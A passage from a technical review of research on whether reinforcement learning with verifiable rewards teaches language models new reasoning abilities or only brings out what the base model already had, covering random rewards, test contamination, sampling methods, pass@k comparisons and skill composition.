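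Training on another problem worked almost as well. It asks what wind speed puts 32 pounds of pressure on 4 square feet of sail, given that pressure varies with the area and the cube of the speed, and that an 8 mph wind puts 4 pounds on 2 square feet. The correct answer is about 12.7 mph, but the training data had 12.8, which the base model gave in 6.3% of its attempts, often enough for training to begin. The model almost never earned a reward on two other problems, one with a wrong answer in the data and one that was too hard, and training on them raised its MATH-500 score much less, to 54.0% and 45.0%.

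The sail problem and its answer, 12.8, contain almost no mathematics that could help with, say, number theory, so the model must have got most of what it needed from pretraining. Training on one problem saves data but not computing power, since the model made more than a million attempts. But the checker only compared answers with 12.8, so it gave no feedback on whether the model's methods for other kinds of problem were sound.

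The model reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training problem within 100 steps, and its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand steps after that. By then, almost every group of answers was all correct and should have given no training signal. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the continued learning to an entropy bonus in their training objective, which rewards varied output. The variety caused occasional mistakes, which restored the signal. Late in training, the model's answers to the training problem turned into multilingual gibberish with the correct calculation mixed in, while its answers to test problems stayed readable.

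Most of the gain came from fixing the model's output and had little to do with reasoning. The base model put a final answer in the required box on only 60% of MATH-500 problems, and about 40% of its responses ended in repetition. When the researchers rewarded any boxed answer, right or wrong, training on the sail problem still raised the score from 36.0% to 65.4%, compared with 68.2% to 74.0% in their runs that rewarded the correct answer. Twenty steps with the entropy bonus and no reward raised it to 63.4%. The starting score was therefore well below what the model could already do.

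The result was also much weaker outside the Qwen family. Training on the sail problem raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average score from 17.5% to 19.0%. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised it only to 19.8%, so one problem again produced most of the gain, but the gain was small. The researchers tested no model above 7 billion weights. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single problem also improved results outside mathematics, in physics, chemistry and biology. A problem written to combine several subjects worked better than naturally occurring problems.

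### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues went further and took away the correct answers. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the same problems under five different rewards.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular: each attempt had a 50% chance | 21.4 |
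| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards can't teach a model mathematics, so the 21.4-point gain must have come from something already in the model. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, Qwen's tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, even though it couldn't run the code. The base model did this in 65% of its answers, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training, even with random rewards, it wrote code in more than 90% of its answers. This can explain only part of the gain, because if both success rates had stayed the same, a model that wrote code in every answer would have scored 60.9%, about 11 points above the base model.

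Random rewards make the model do more of whatever it was already likely to do. Shao and colleagues trace this to the clip, which limits how far training can move a token's probability. Without it, random upward and downward pushes should roughly cancel out. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Reasoning or Memorization?* With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.50 has limits of 0.40 and 0.60. If its probability falls below 0.40, the clip blocks further downward pushes but allows upward ones, so the probability recovers. Above 0.60, the clip blocks upward pushes and allows downward ones, so the probability falls back. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02. Since no probability can exceed 1, the clip never corrects a rise, and the token's probability drifts upward over many updates.

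Whether random or wrong rewards help depends on the model's habits. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models barely improved with them, and some got worse. Qwen could improve as much without training as it did with these rewards. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same researchers, describes an irrelevant prompt that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the standard prompt. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues write that such gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

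### Had Qwen already seen the test?

Another possible explanation for Qwen's gains is that its pretraining data included the problems and solutions in MATH-500, which has been public for years. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving models only the first part of each problem. Given "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question with "it true that 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect *n*th power?" and answered it correctly. When they gave models the first 60% of each problem, the results were as follows.

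| Model and test | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen model, so Qwen could not have memorised it. Qwen reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 endings word for word, which is hard to explain unless it had been trained on them.

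Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on new, randomly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards improved the model steadily, until it beat the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. They conclude that random rewards had helped on MATH-500 by getting the model to recite memorized answers. But the arithmetic problems also differ from MATH-500 in ways other than being new. Each is a long calculation with a decimal answer, and the reward depended on how close the model's answer was.

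Shao and colleagues' own results on AIME, an American competition for strong school students, allow a cleaner comparison. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training data ended, correct rewards did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, but the pattern is what we would expect if the model had memorised earlier problems.

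*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), another study of random rewards, disputes this explanation. It argues that its results are free of contamination because its training problems come from datasets that Qwen's developers don't list among their sources. This is weak evidence, since copies of the problems could appear elsewhere on the web, and Wu and colleagues' complaint is about the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) is too quick to assume contamination. It identifies layers of the network that seem to switch Qwen from reasoning to recall, but its tests treat every question that went from wrong to right during training as leaked. For some of those questions, Qwen may simply have started giving its answer in a readable form.

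Memorisation can't account for everything either. Minerva Math is a set of 272 science and mathematics problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.37% of them when given the first 60% of the text. Training on the sail problem raised the same model's Minerva score from 11.0% to 27.9%, and putting the solved sail problem in the prompt, with no training, raised it to 30.1%. The model had apparently not memorised these answers, and one example was enough to make it produce more correct ones, though some of the gain may again come from formatting.

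The base model already had the answers it recites, too. The contamination evidence is therefore consistent with the reweighting account, but it greatly weakens the claim that RLVR brought out reasoning.

### Getting the same answers by sampling

If reinforcement learning only makes some of the base model's answers more common, a better way of choosing among those answers should work as well. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tests this with a method called power sampling. The method raises the base model's probability for each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This is the formula for the penalised optimum again, with the logarithm of the base model's probability for the answer as the reward and β equal to one third.

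A simpler method, low-temperature sampling, does the same to each token separately, which can favor different answers. Suppose a solution can open in one of two ways. Opening A has a probability of 0.40 and leads to a single continuation. Opening B has a probability of 0.60 and leads to three equally likely continuations, so each of its complete answers has a probability of 0.20. Low-temperature sampling chooses the opening using only the two openings' probabilities, and picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling uses the probabilities of complete answers, and picks A 84% of the time because A's one answer is more likely than any of B's three.

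Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate. The model writes a draft, the program picks a random point, and the model rewrites everything after it. The program then keeps or rejects the new version according to how probable each is, and repeats this many times. The method uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. These are the scores on MATH-500:

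| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |

Power sampling beat GRPO for all three models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, but the win is less impressive because the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, lowering the temperature recovered two-thirds of the GRPO gain on MATH-500, so much of the benefit of reinforcement learning there came from making the model's outputs less random. The Phi comparison is weak evidence because Microsoft had already post-trained that model, and GRPO barely improved its mathematics and made its programming worse.

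Power sampling did much less well on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On the 2024 AIME problems, the model scored 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with power sampling and 23.1% after GRPO. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 points and GRPO added 13.3. Over long answers, power sampling roughly doubled the share that ended in repetition, from 6.7% to 13.1%, because repetitive text is highly probable and the method favors probable text. The probable answer to a hard problem is also often wrong, and power sampling has no checker to detect the error.

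Zhang and colleagues also measured where the gain from reinforcement learning comes from. They generated text with the base model, but used the GRPO-trained model's choice wherever the two models' top choices for the next token differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model scored 10.0%, the combination 18.4% and the trained model 19.3%, so changing those tokens produced about 90% of the gain.

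These answers averaged 6,217 tokens, so taking 4% of them from the trained model meant about 250 borrowed choices in each answer. The first was always "Alright". Making the base model start with that word and choose the rest itself recovered 35% of the gain, whereas on the easier MATH-500 a similar opening, "Okay", had been enough for Olmo to match its RL-trained version. Zhang and colleagues couldn't replace the later choices with fixed rules, such as inserting "Wait" at intervals. Using the base model's own top choice at the same positions gave a score 3.7 points lower than using the trained model's choices. The base model could write most of a good solution, but it needed the trained model to make the right choice at certain points.

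### Steering the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, steered a base model by changing its activations, the values that its layers pass along as it reads. They first sorted the sentences that a reasoning model writes into 5 to 15 types, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each type, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the base model write that type of sentence when added to its activations. The base model then worked on problems while the reasoning model also predicted each next token. Where their predictions differed, a program identified the type of step the reasoning model was about to take and added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

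They tested this on four models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights, that had learned to reason purely by reinforcement learning. Averaged over three sets of mathematics problems, steering recovered about 76% of the gap between the base and reasoning models while affecting only 5% to 12% of tokens. The largest base model rose from 69.5% to 95.5% on grade-school problems, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model, and from 61.1% to 81.8% on MATH-500, compared with 95.8%. In control tests on two of the models, random vectors made the base model worse, and choosing the type of step at random recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap, so the gains depended on applying the right vector at the right moment.

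Steering recovered only 11% for models that had instead learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation can teach it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may just be worse at capturing what imitation changes.

In this experiment, the reasoning model determines when to intervene and with which type of step, and the researchers trained the vectors to reproduce its next tokens. Knowing when to doubt a result is arguably a good part of reasoning, and the base model didn't supply that. All four reinforcement-learning pairs also start from Qwen2.5 base models. Wu and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter version could complete 21.2% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem's text, so some of what the vectors brought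 out may have been memorized.

Apart from the steering tests, these experiments used models of at most 8 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Larger models could differ in either direction. A larger base model probably has more rare solutions for training to find. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models with 35 billion and 120 billion weights can solve difficult problems without any examples, though only in a small share of attempts. But laboratories also train larger models for much longer, which gives them more chances to build on early successes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) finds that RLVR makes correct answers more likely but narrows the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts. That study was also limited to openly available models, of up to 32 billion weights. Shao and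 colleagues claim that RLVR triggers latent abilities and doesn't teach new ones, but only for the amounts of computing that open-source projects use.

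## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

To test whether reinforcement learning adds abilities, researchers can give the base model many attempts at the problems the trained model solves. If training only made the base model's own solutions more common, the base model should solve all of these problems with enough attempts. Problems it never solves, however often it tries, would suggest that training added abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues ran this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They concluded that the trained models had stayed within the limits of their base models, and researchers have argued about that conclusion ever since.

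### When the base model overtakes

Yue and colleagues took open models that other groups had trained with RLVR and compared each one with the model it started from. In mathematics, they tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, on problems ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at every problem.

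The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The starting models also overtook their trained versions in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, though these starting models had already been through some post-training.

Suppose a base model solves each problem in a test on 2% of its attempts. Training then raises the success rate to 90% on four-fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest.

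| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 72% |
| 10 | 18% | 80% |
| 80 | 80% | 80% |
| 256 | 99% | 80% |

Anyone who asks each question once will much prefer the trained model, although it can no longer solve a fifth of the problems.

The loss was much smaller when Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

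| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | New problems, one attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 150, the model had made most of its gain on new problems at one attempt and had lost less than a point at 256 attempts. Over the next 300 steps, it gained only 3.2 more points at one attempt and lost another 4.4 at 256. The researchers also tried five other reinforcement learning algorithms, and three ended above the base model at 256 attempts, by at most 0.6 points. This is good evidence that training hardly widened the range of problems the model could solve. The evidence that training narrows the range is weaker, because the size of the loss depends on how long training lasts.

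The two models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They had both models answer two AIME problems 16 times each, then measured the base model's perplexity on all the answers. Its perplexity on the trained model's answers was as low as on the more predictable of its own. But perplexity is an average over every token, so it can be low even when a few tokens are very unlikely. Suppose a 1,000-token answer contains ten tokens that the base model gives a 1% probability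 each. The answer's perplexity is only about 5% higher than if those ten had been certain, yet the base model would choose all ten just once in 10<sup>20</sup> attempts. Zhang and colleagues found that about 4% of tokens produce most of the gain from reinforcement learning, so low perplexity is weak evidence that the base model could have written these solutions.

The most useful comparison was with a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning written by another model, R1. This model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts. The test can therefore detect when training widens a model's range of abilities, which strengthens the evidence that reinforcement learning did not widen it.

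### Lucky guesses

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A language model's wrong answers aren't spread evenly, but with so many attempts it may well get credit for problems it can't solve.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, tried to exclude correct answers reached by guessing. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the answer is right and a second language model judges the reasoning correct. They used it to compare Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. By this measure, the trained model stayed well ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even at 1,024 attempts. It had little advantage on two easier tests, where the base model needed only a few attempts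 to do well, and none on Minerva.

Approval by the judge that Wen and colleagues used is poor evidence of sound reasoning. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer alone. The judge approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the altered ones. Two larger judges also approved the altered solutions as often as the originals. The audit doesn't overturn the AIME result, because one wrong number is a subtle error and a base model's bad reasoning may be easier to spot. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the extra check matters less for newer models, lowering scores by an average of 4.1 points for the current generation, compared with 19.7 for an older one.

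Reading the solutions by hand suggests that the base models' success is not just lucky guessing. Yue and colleagues took the grade-school problems that a model had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read every solution that reached the correct answer. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, after they removed those that were easy to guess, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained one. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) likewise reports that most correct answers in a sample read by hand had valid reasoning. These samples are small, but the starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where it is very hard to pass every test by luck.

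Wen and colleagues also explain why training that checks only final answers should still improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts reason soundly and reach the right answer 90% of the time, while the other 80% reason badly and reach it 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.44. In GRPO, a sound attempt has an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.26) ÷ 0.44, or about 1.46, and an unsound one about −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. But the model must already produce some sound attempts, so in this argument training makes existing reasoning more common, which is also what Yue and colleagues believe happens.

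### Impractical budgets and lost variety

Another objection is that nobody uses a model this way. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32 attempts, because larger numbers reward repeated guessing and blur the differences between models. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its attempts. Pass@*k* turns out to be a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

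pass@*k* = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *k*(1 − τ)<sup>*k*−1</sup> Cover(τ) dτ.

With one attempt, every level of reliability τ counts equally. With 256 attempts, more than 99% of the weight falls on values of τ below 2%, so the score depends almost entirely on whether the model ever succeeds. In the invented example above, the trained model solves 80% of the problems at least half the time, while the base model solves none of them that reliably.

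Cover@τ is the better guide to what a user will get, but Yue and colleagues wanted to know what a model could do at all. For that purpose, a rare success is worth counting unless it was a guess.

It's harder to tell whether the trained models had lost abilities or only variety, because training makes a model's answers more alike, and 256 attempts may repeat only a few approaches. To test this, Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's. It then solved slightly more problems, but still fewer than the base model. Making 32 attempts at each problem during training instead of 8 also helped a little at high *k*, while a small penalty for drifting from the starting model greatly reduced pass@128 and left pass@1 about the same. Neither change let the trained model overtake the base model at high *k*.

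Comparing total scores can also miss newly solved problems. If a model learns to solve five new problems but can no longer solve ten old ones, its pass@*k* falls by the same amount as if it had learned to solve no new ones and lost five.

### Longer training

ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, tests whether earlier studies had stopped training too soon. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers suspected that earlier experiments had often trained on a single subject, such as mathematics, and for too few steps for the model to start exploring. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, summarise ProRL's main claim as being that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even under extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues add that the ProRL researchers saw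 new reasoning patterns but also acknowledged a loss in pass@*k*. Prolonged training may therefore add some solutions while removing others.

Wen and colleagues also cite AceReason-Nemotron, a 2025 project, which found that reinforcement learning improved pass@*k* up to 1,024 attempts. The improvement was especially persistent on a recent set of programming problems, where guessing can't explain much of the success. Yue and colleagues found otherwise in programming, so their result doesn't hold for every training recipe.

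Experiments with longer training show what a different training recipe can do, but they don't control for what the model already knew. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that when an ordinary language model shows a new behaviour, researchers usually can't tell whether the base model lacked it, rarely produced it or had seen it in its pretraining data.

### Combining skills the model already has

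Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, built a more controlled task. They wrote 25 functions that each change a string of letters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes repeated letters, turning "balloon" into "balon", and another reverses a string. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until it could apply each function from its name alone. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another, such as reversing "balon" to get "nolab", and rewarded only the final answer. They kept some functions out of this second stage for testing.

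| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

The model can't have memorised these problems, because the names mean nothing outside the experiment. More reinforcement learning wasn't enough by itself (first row), and neither was practice on combined problems (second row). With both, the model's accuracy on chains of four functions rose from 1% to 15%, even though it had never trained on such chains.

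Yuan and colleagues also repeated the pass@*k* test. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as the number of attempts grew, as in the study by Yue and colleagues. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 at 1,024. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier studies had used problems the base model could already solve, so models could earn rewards without learning anything new. One result from Yue and colleagues fits this explanation, since Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% of MATH-500 within 256 attempts before any reinforcement learning.

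The skill also carried over to Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, such as making 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number problems without reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning on the string problems alone, it solved 35% if those problems included two-function ones and about 20% if they covered only single functions. A model that had practised combining functions but never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

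Still, the model may not have learned to combine functions from scratch. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that a large pretrained model may already contain patterns of this kind, and Llama's pretraining data certainly included a lot of code in which one function calls another. The starting model may also have picked up a habit of looking for only one function, and reinforcement learning may partly have broken that habit. It had just been trained on more than 100,000 solutions that each used a single function, and more than half of its mistakes on three-function problems came from ignoring the combination, for example by working out only one function.

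Other experiments disagree about how readily models learn to combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills made models good at each, but that they almost always failed when a problem needed two at once. This fits the first row of the table. *Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Yuan and colleagues' results. It reports that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five sub-problems helped only if the model had earlier been fine-tuned on some two-part chains, even though the model already had each separate skill. The results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began with chains of two, which their starting model sometimes got right. A model that never finishes a chain of three gets no reward to learn from.

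Training on combined problems also helps in ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) compares training on single problems with training on linked pairs. Training on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. But the models in *Composition-RL* could already solve many of the chains without this practice, so their gains don't show that they had lacked the ability.

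### A model whose pretraining data is known

To avoid the problem of unknown pretraining data, Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a small model from scratch on data they generated. The data were strings that change one step at a time under fixed rules. If one rule replaces "ae" with "c" and another replaces "bc" with "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". During reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to a single letter, and it received a reward if it used the right format and ended on the right letter.

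The researchers limited each answer to 256 tokens and made the harder problems too long to solve within that limit by applying one rule at a time. To solve those, the model had to take shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

The pretrained model failed all 32 of the hardest problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After more than 32,000 failures and no successes, its average success rate was very probably below one in 10,000. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. For roughly the first 5,000 training steps, it mostly became better at applying single rules. It then began to merge rules it already knew into shortcuts, and by about training step 12,500 it was using these shortcuts more often than single rules. The researchers could check every step of a solution against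 the rules, which excludes lucky guesses.

They got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, which they trained to simplify logic circuits. Before reinforcement learning, they taught it to remove one component at a time. On four sets of 40 circuits that were too large for this method, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits in the respective sets within 16 attempts. It also applied a simplification that the training had never shown or required, and did so correctly on 7 of 9 circuits.

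The 256-token limit on answers is partly responsible for these results. The small model had already learned all the rules needed for the hardest problems, and it might have solved some of them by its slower method if it had been allowed a few more steps. Reinforcement learning clearly gave it a faster method. Whether that counts as a new ability depends on whether the token limit is part of the task.

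### How many attempts should count?

Whether a base model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it is allowed, which is why Li and Liu define accessible support by what a model can produce in practice. The table below shows how many attempts a model needs for a 95% chance of at least one success, and how much text it would write at 5,000 tokens per attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed | Tokens written |
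|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 745,000 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | 15 million |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 15 billion |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 15 trillion |

In this case, finding one solution to one problem would take fifteen trillion tokens, about as much text as a laboratory might use to pretrain an entire model. It would also require checking three billion answers. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen a solution that almost never appears, so an ability that shows up once in a billion attempts is, in practice, absent.

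The dispute is partly about how many attempts to allow the base model, because no sharp boundary separates a solution that appears once in 50 attempts from one that appears once in a billion. If the base model gets 1,000 attempts per problem, most of the gains that Yue and colleagues measured count as elicitation. With that many attempts, the gains on the hardest problems in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues and by Abdulsalam and colleagues look more like new abilities.

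A base model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it fails 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in 340. The strength of a claim that the base model lacked an ability therefore depends on how many attempts were made.

Li and Liu distinguish rare solutions from solutions behind what they call a barrier. The model sometimes produces a rare solution in full, so training can select it. A solution behind a barrier requires a series of unlikely steps, and the model almost never completes them all through ordinary sampling. They argue that to reach such a solution, training has to change which attempts the model makes, for example by saving promising partial solutions, rewarding good intermediate steps or giving the model tools.

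Training on easier problems can also help a model learn to solve harder ones. Suppose a hard problem takes three habits, and the base model shows each of them, independently, in one attempt in 1,000. All three will appear together only once in a billion attempts, so training on the hard problem alone will fail. If the training set also includes easier problems that each need only one of the habits, the model will solve those about once in 1,000 attempts, which is often enough to train on. If training then raises the rate of each habit to 50%, all three will appear together in one attempt in eight. The calculation for the penalised optimum did not include this effect because it treated every problem separately.

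When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained their small model with reinforcement learning, 60% of the problems were short enough to solve one rule at a time. The model learned its shortcuts only after it had become better at single rules. Yuan and colleagues' model likewise moved from chains of two functions to longer ones. Reinforcement learning can therefore build abilities that the base model had almost no chance of showing, but it needs parts that the base model already produces often enough to earn a reward.

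## What the base model must already contain

The same post-training can help one base model far more than another, because base models differ in which useful steps they already produce. Shao and colleagues found that random rewards greatly improved Qwen but did little for Llama, although memorised test problems may explain part of that difference. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference in a game. Memorisation is a less likely explanation there, because both models started with similarly low scores.

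### Checking and backtracking

Gandhi and colleagues trained two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown with the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Countdown, which Yuan and colleagues also used, is a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

The researchers then looked for four habits in the models' answers: checking a result, backtracking from an approach that isn't working, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen did all four more often than Llama. It also did them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which has over 20 times as many weights and still rarely backtracked.

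Checking and backtracking help in Countdown because they let a model try several combinations in one answer. If each combination has a 5% chance of being right, a model that tries ten succeeds about 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a model that stops at its first. Reinforcement learning then has many more successes to learn from, and training on them also strengthens the checking and backtracking that produced them.

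To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that used those habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the solutions. Llama now matched or beat Qwen. Solutions with wrong final answers worked just as well, so the improvement didn't come from seeing right answers. Llama still finished at only 30% to 35% when the examples had empty reasoning, or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, so longer answers didn't help without the habits.

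These examples all came from the game, so the researchers also tried adding the habits through more general text. They selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of this text. After reinforcement learning, Llama did about as well as Qwen. It showed only a limited improvement when the rewritten pages had few signs of the habits.

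The 8.3 million tokens are less than two millionths of a 5-trillion-token pretraining run. Llama's pretraining data probably included checking and backtracking, since Gandhi and colleagues found occasional examples of both in ordinary mathematical web text. The extra training may therefore have made Llama use habits it already had. The experiment covers two small models and one game, and other tasks may depend on other habits.

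### Complete solutions and component skills

A model can have good habits and still lack a skill that the task needs. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes measuring two properties of a base model before reinforcement learning begins. One is full-solution support, the model's ability to produce a complete correct solution within a practical number of attempts. Qu estimates it by pass@*k* at the largest *k* the researcher can run. Full-solution support is similar to Li and Liu's accessible support.

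Primitive coverage is the model's ability to carry out each step of a solution when the prompt tells it which step to do and supplies everything the step needs. If the model performs step *j* correctly with probability *q*<sub>*j*</sub>, then

coverage = min(*q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub>, …, *q*<sub>*m*</sub>).

For example, a model that is 98%, 95% and 20% accurate on three steps has a coverage of 20%, because an error in the weakest step can ruin the whole solution. Qu combines the two measurements as follows.

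| Complete solutions | Individual steps | Qu's name for the case | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Reliable | Amplification | Reinforcement learning on final answers |
| Very rare | Reliable | Composition-limited | Examples of combined steps, easier problems first, or rewards for partial progress |
| Very rare | Unreliable | Acquisition-limited | Mid-training or fine-tuning on the missing skills |
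| Within reach | Unreliable | Diagnostic mismatch | Checking whether the model memorised the answers or solves the problem another way |

In the amplification case, Qu expects reinforcement learning to raise pass@1 much more than pass@*k* at high *k*. If a composition-limited model learns to combine its skills, both measures should rise. The boundaries between the cases are gradual, and Qu does not yet have a rule for separating them.

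Qu tested the scheme with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end. Operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. For example, F turns 48213 into 82134, and G then turns 82134 into 12134. Each test problem combined two to four operations and used both F and G.

Qu fine-tuned three small models on different sets of examples, then trained every version with the same reinforcement learning, which gave a reward only when all the steps were correct. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on 150 new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

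| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
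| F and G separately, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

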